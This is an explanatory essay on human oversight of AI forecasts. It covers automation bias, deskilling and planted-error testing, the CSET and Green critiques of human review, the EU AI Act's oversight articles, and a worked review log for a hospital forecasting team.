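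Both groups got advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, abstention raised acceptance of this advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who rated their skill highly also tended to find the task less tiring when the AI sometimes gave no advice, which may explain why they became more receptive.

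The AI's advice was always correct, and the researchers withheld it at random, so the result doesn't show that abstention helps people catch errors. Abstention could even lead people to miss more of them. If a confident manager believes that the model abstains whenever it is unreliable, she may place more trust in the forecast of 140 in the week of the closure because the model didn't abstain.

### Accountability and training

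In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other goals didn't reduce the bias, so it seems to matter what people are held accountable for.

Forecasts make accountability harder, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly. If a hospital blames a manager for every override that turns out badly but blames nobody when she follows a bad forecast, she will learn to follow the model. The hospital could instead ask what she knew when she made each decision and judge her results over many weeks.

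Training works better if people experience the tool's failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete. For the manager, useful practice cases would be past weeks when the hospital's own model failed because of a stale data feed, a moved holiday or an unusual event.

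### Planted errors and the cost of vigilance

Airports use planted errors to measure attention. Their software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to an X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This lets the airport measure how often screeners detect weapons without waiting for real ones. It also makes targets less rare, which helps because people miss rare targets more often. In an X-ray-style search task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

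When errors are rare, each one also costs more to find because someone has to check more forecasts to catch it, as with the manager's Friday checks. A hospital may reasonably stop checking if finding an error would cost it more than the error itself.

Reviewers have less incentive to check forecasts carefully as the AI becomes more reliable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as reliability improves. An organisation may then rely entirely on the AI, delay using it, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps its staff attentive.

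A hospital could test whether the manager catches errors by occasionally showing her a forecast built from the wrong week's data. The analyst would have to tell her it was false as soon as she submits her answer, before anyone sets the rota. The false forecasts should resemble real failures, since a manager who catches a forecast of 1,400 arrivals may still miss a wrong but plausible forecast of 140. Too many false forecasts could also make her reject good ones. If she catches seven out of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

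### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can leave people with a harder job. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that rarely changes, and they lose skills they don't use. Yet handling a failure usually takes more skill than ordinary work. The first people to supervise an automated system learned by doing the job themselves, but their successors may never get that practice. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

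Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

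The drop is worrying, but the AI may not have caused it. Budzyń and colleagues didn't choose at random which doctors would be exposed to AI, and had no comparison centres that never used it. Patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the analysis didn't capture. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study counted 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI.

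Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. A loss of skill large enough to cancel the AI's help could explain this, but so could a change in patients or workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's signal, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse.

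How people use an AI probably affects what they learn. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment with 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. All of them counted as "humans in the loop", but they worked in three ways, with different effects on their skills. A manager keeps practising every week if she makes a serious forecast of her own before seeing the model's, but she practises very little if she only clicks "approve".

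### How organisations shape reliance

A hospital's rules and habits can push its staff towards either error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses three cases to separate the effects of the user, the design and the organisation.

CSET's case study about users is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs the driver's constant attention. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the system, Tesla's president wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. According to CSET, the driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts.

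In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. The company provided no training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. American regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later. The case suggests that a warning has little effect on someone who already believes the system doesn't need supervision.

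The design case compares Airbus, whose software normally stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, which has traditionally left the pilot more authority. Accidents have happened under both approaches, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither is free of risk. They say a maker should apply its approach consistently and tell experienced users about any exceptions. For the hospital, this means telling the manager about every change to the model. If an updated model starts using flu reports and nobody tells her, she may keep adding patients for flu herself.

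The US Army's procedures for its Patriot air-defence missiles favoured trusting the system, and in 2003 Patriot units mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft. The US Navy's procedures for its Aegis air-defence system favoured human judgement, but the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, still shot down an airliner. Training and procedures can therefore reduce one kind of error while leaving people exposed to the other. Requiring the manager to justify every override would probably increase over-reliance on the forecast, and telling her to trust her experience would increase under-reliance.

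### Green's case against human oversight policies

Many laws require a person to review an algorithm's decisions in case the algorithm is faulty. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, guidelines and related documents. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

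Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He cites evidence that judges' overrides often do harm, and that London police overestimated a facial recognition system's accuracy threefold. Training and instructions to verify the output don't reliably remove automation bias, and explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

His second objection follows from the first. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject. The review then makes a faulty system look safe. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer who clicked "approve" rather than on the managers who bought the system.

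Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the review is not genuine. This test counts against accurate models, because reviewers have good reason to agree with them often. If a model's recommendations are right 95% of the time and an official overrides 20% of them, at least three-quarters of the overrides reject a correct recommendation.

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures often come from poor conditions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call automation bias a tractable problem and recommend better training, interfaces and procedures, though they accept that a human in the loop can't prevent every accident. Green himself mentions the child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where call workers overrode many faulty scores. Much of his other evidence comes from online participants or from officials without a tested system of review, so it doesn't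 show what trained reviewers with enough time could do.

But we can't know whether that reply is right until somebody measures the results. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of human review works, and get public approval before using it. A defender of human review who wants it to be well resourced and tested could accept most of this. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do without such evidence. Green would not use the algorithm, while many existing policies allow it as long as a person makes the final decision. His position is more convincing when a mistake could send someone to jail than when it could mean scheduling two more nurses than a hospital needs.

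### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

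Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses part of Green's complaint, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because the bias can persist after training.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, but amendments that took effect in July delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A forecast of total arrivals for a staff rota probably isn't high-risk, so a review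 at the manager's hospital would be voluntary.

### A review log for one team

Suppose the hospital now forecasts arrivals every day and keeps a log. Before the manager sees the model's forecast, she enters her own. The software then adds the model's version, its forecast, the 90% range and any warnings. She enters the final number and, if she has overridden the model, picks a reason from a fixed list. Later the analyst adds the actual arrivals and notes anything the hospital did that might have changed them, such as diverting ambulances. Nobody can edit an entry after submitting it.

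As before, a forecast within 15 patients of the outcome counts as right. For simplicity, suppose the manager always chooses either her own number or the model's. After 200 days, the log contains these results.

| Before the final choice | Days | Final forecast right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 90 |
| Only the manager right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the model right | 60 | 39 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |

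The manager alone was right on 55% of days, the model on 75%, and the final forecast on 70.5%. Seeing the model's forecast helped her a lot, but the hospital would have done better by always using it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. By these definitions, she over-relied on 8 of the 20 days when only she was right (40%) and under-relied on 21 of the 60 days when only the model was right (35%). Rosbach and colleagues would divide the 8 days by all 200 and report 4% over-reliance, so the team should write down which denominator it uses. She may have judged well even on a day that counts as over-reliance or under-reliance.

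Her reasons are more informative. She kept her own number on 33 of the days when only one forecast was right.

| Reason for the override | Only the manager right | Only the model right |
|---|---|---|
| A specific event missing from the model | 10 | 4 |
| A general feeling that the forecast was wrong | 2 | 17 |

If she had followed the model on the 19 days in the second row, the final forecast would have been right on 156 days, or 78%, which is better than the model alone. The evidence against her overrides based on general feelings is strong, since a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would rarely happen by chance. The evidence for her event-based overrides is much weaker, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen about 18% of the time even if they made no difference. The team should therefore keep allowing event-based overrides and look again after another 200 days.

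The team should agree in advance which results will change the arrangement, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome one.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Final forecasts are less accurate than the model's | Use the model's forecast by default and allow overrides only for listed reasons |
| The manager often gives up a right estimate | Show her the model's inputs and give her more time |
| The 90% range contains 165 of 200 outcomes, when about 180 were expected | Widen the range and look for a change in the data or the town |
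| The manager's first estimates get worse compared with a simple average of recent days | Add practice on past cases and check her workload |
| She misses most planted errors | Redesign the review, and don't count on it to catch failures |

Her estimates could get worse just because arrivals have become harder to predict, which is why the comparison with the simple average in the fourth row matters. The team should also compare the size of the errors, since missing by 60 patients does much more harm than missing by 16.

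When the hospital across town closes, the analyst should start a new block in the log, because combining the new results with those from the earlier 200 days would hide a sudden failure for months. Someone outside the forecasting team should have the authority to suspend the model after a few large misses in the same direction, and to reinstate it once its new forecasts are more accurate than the manager's.
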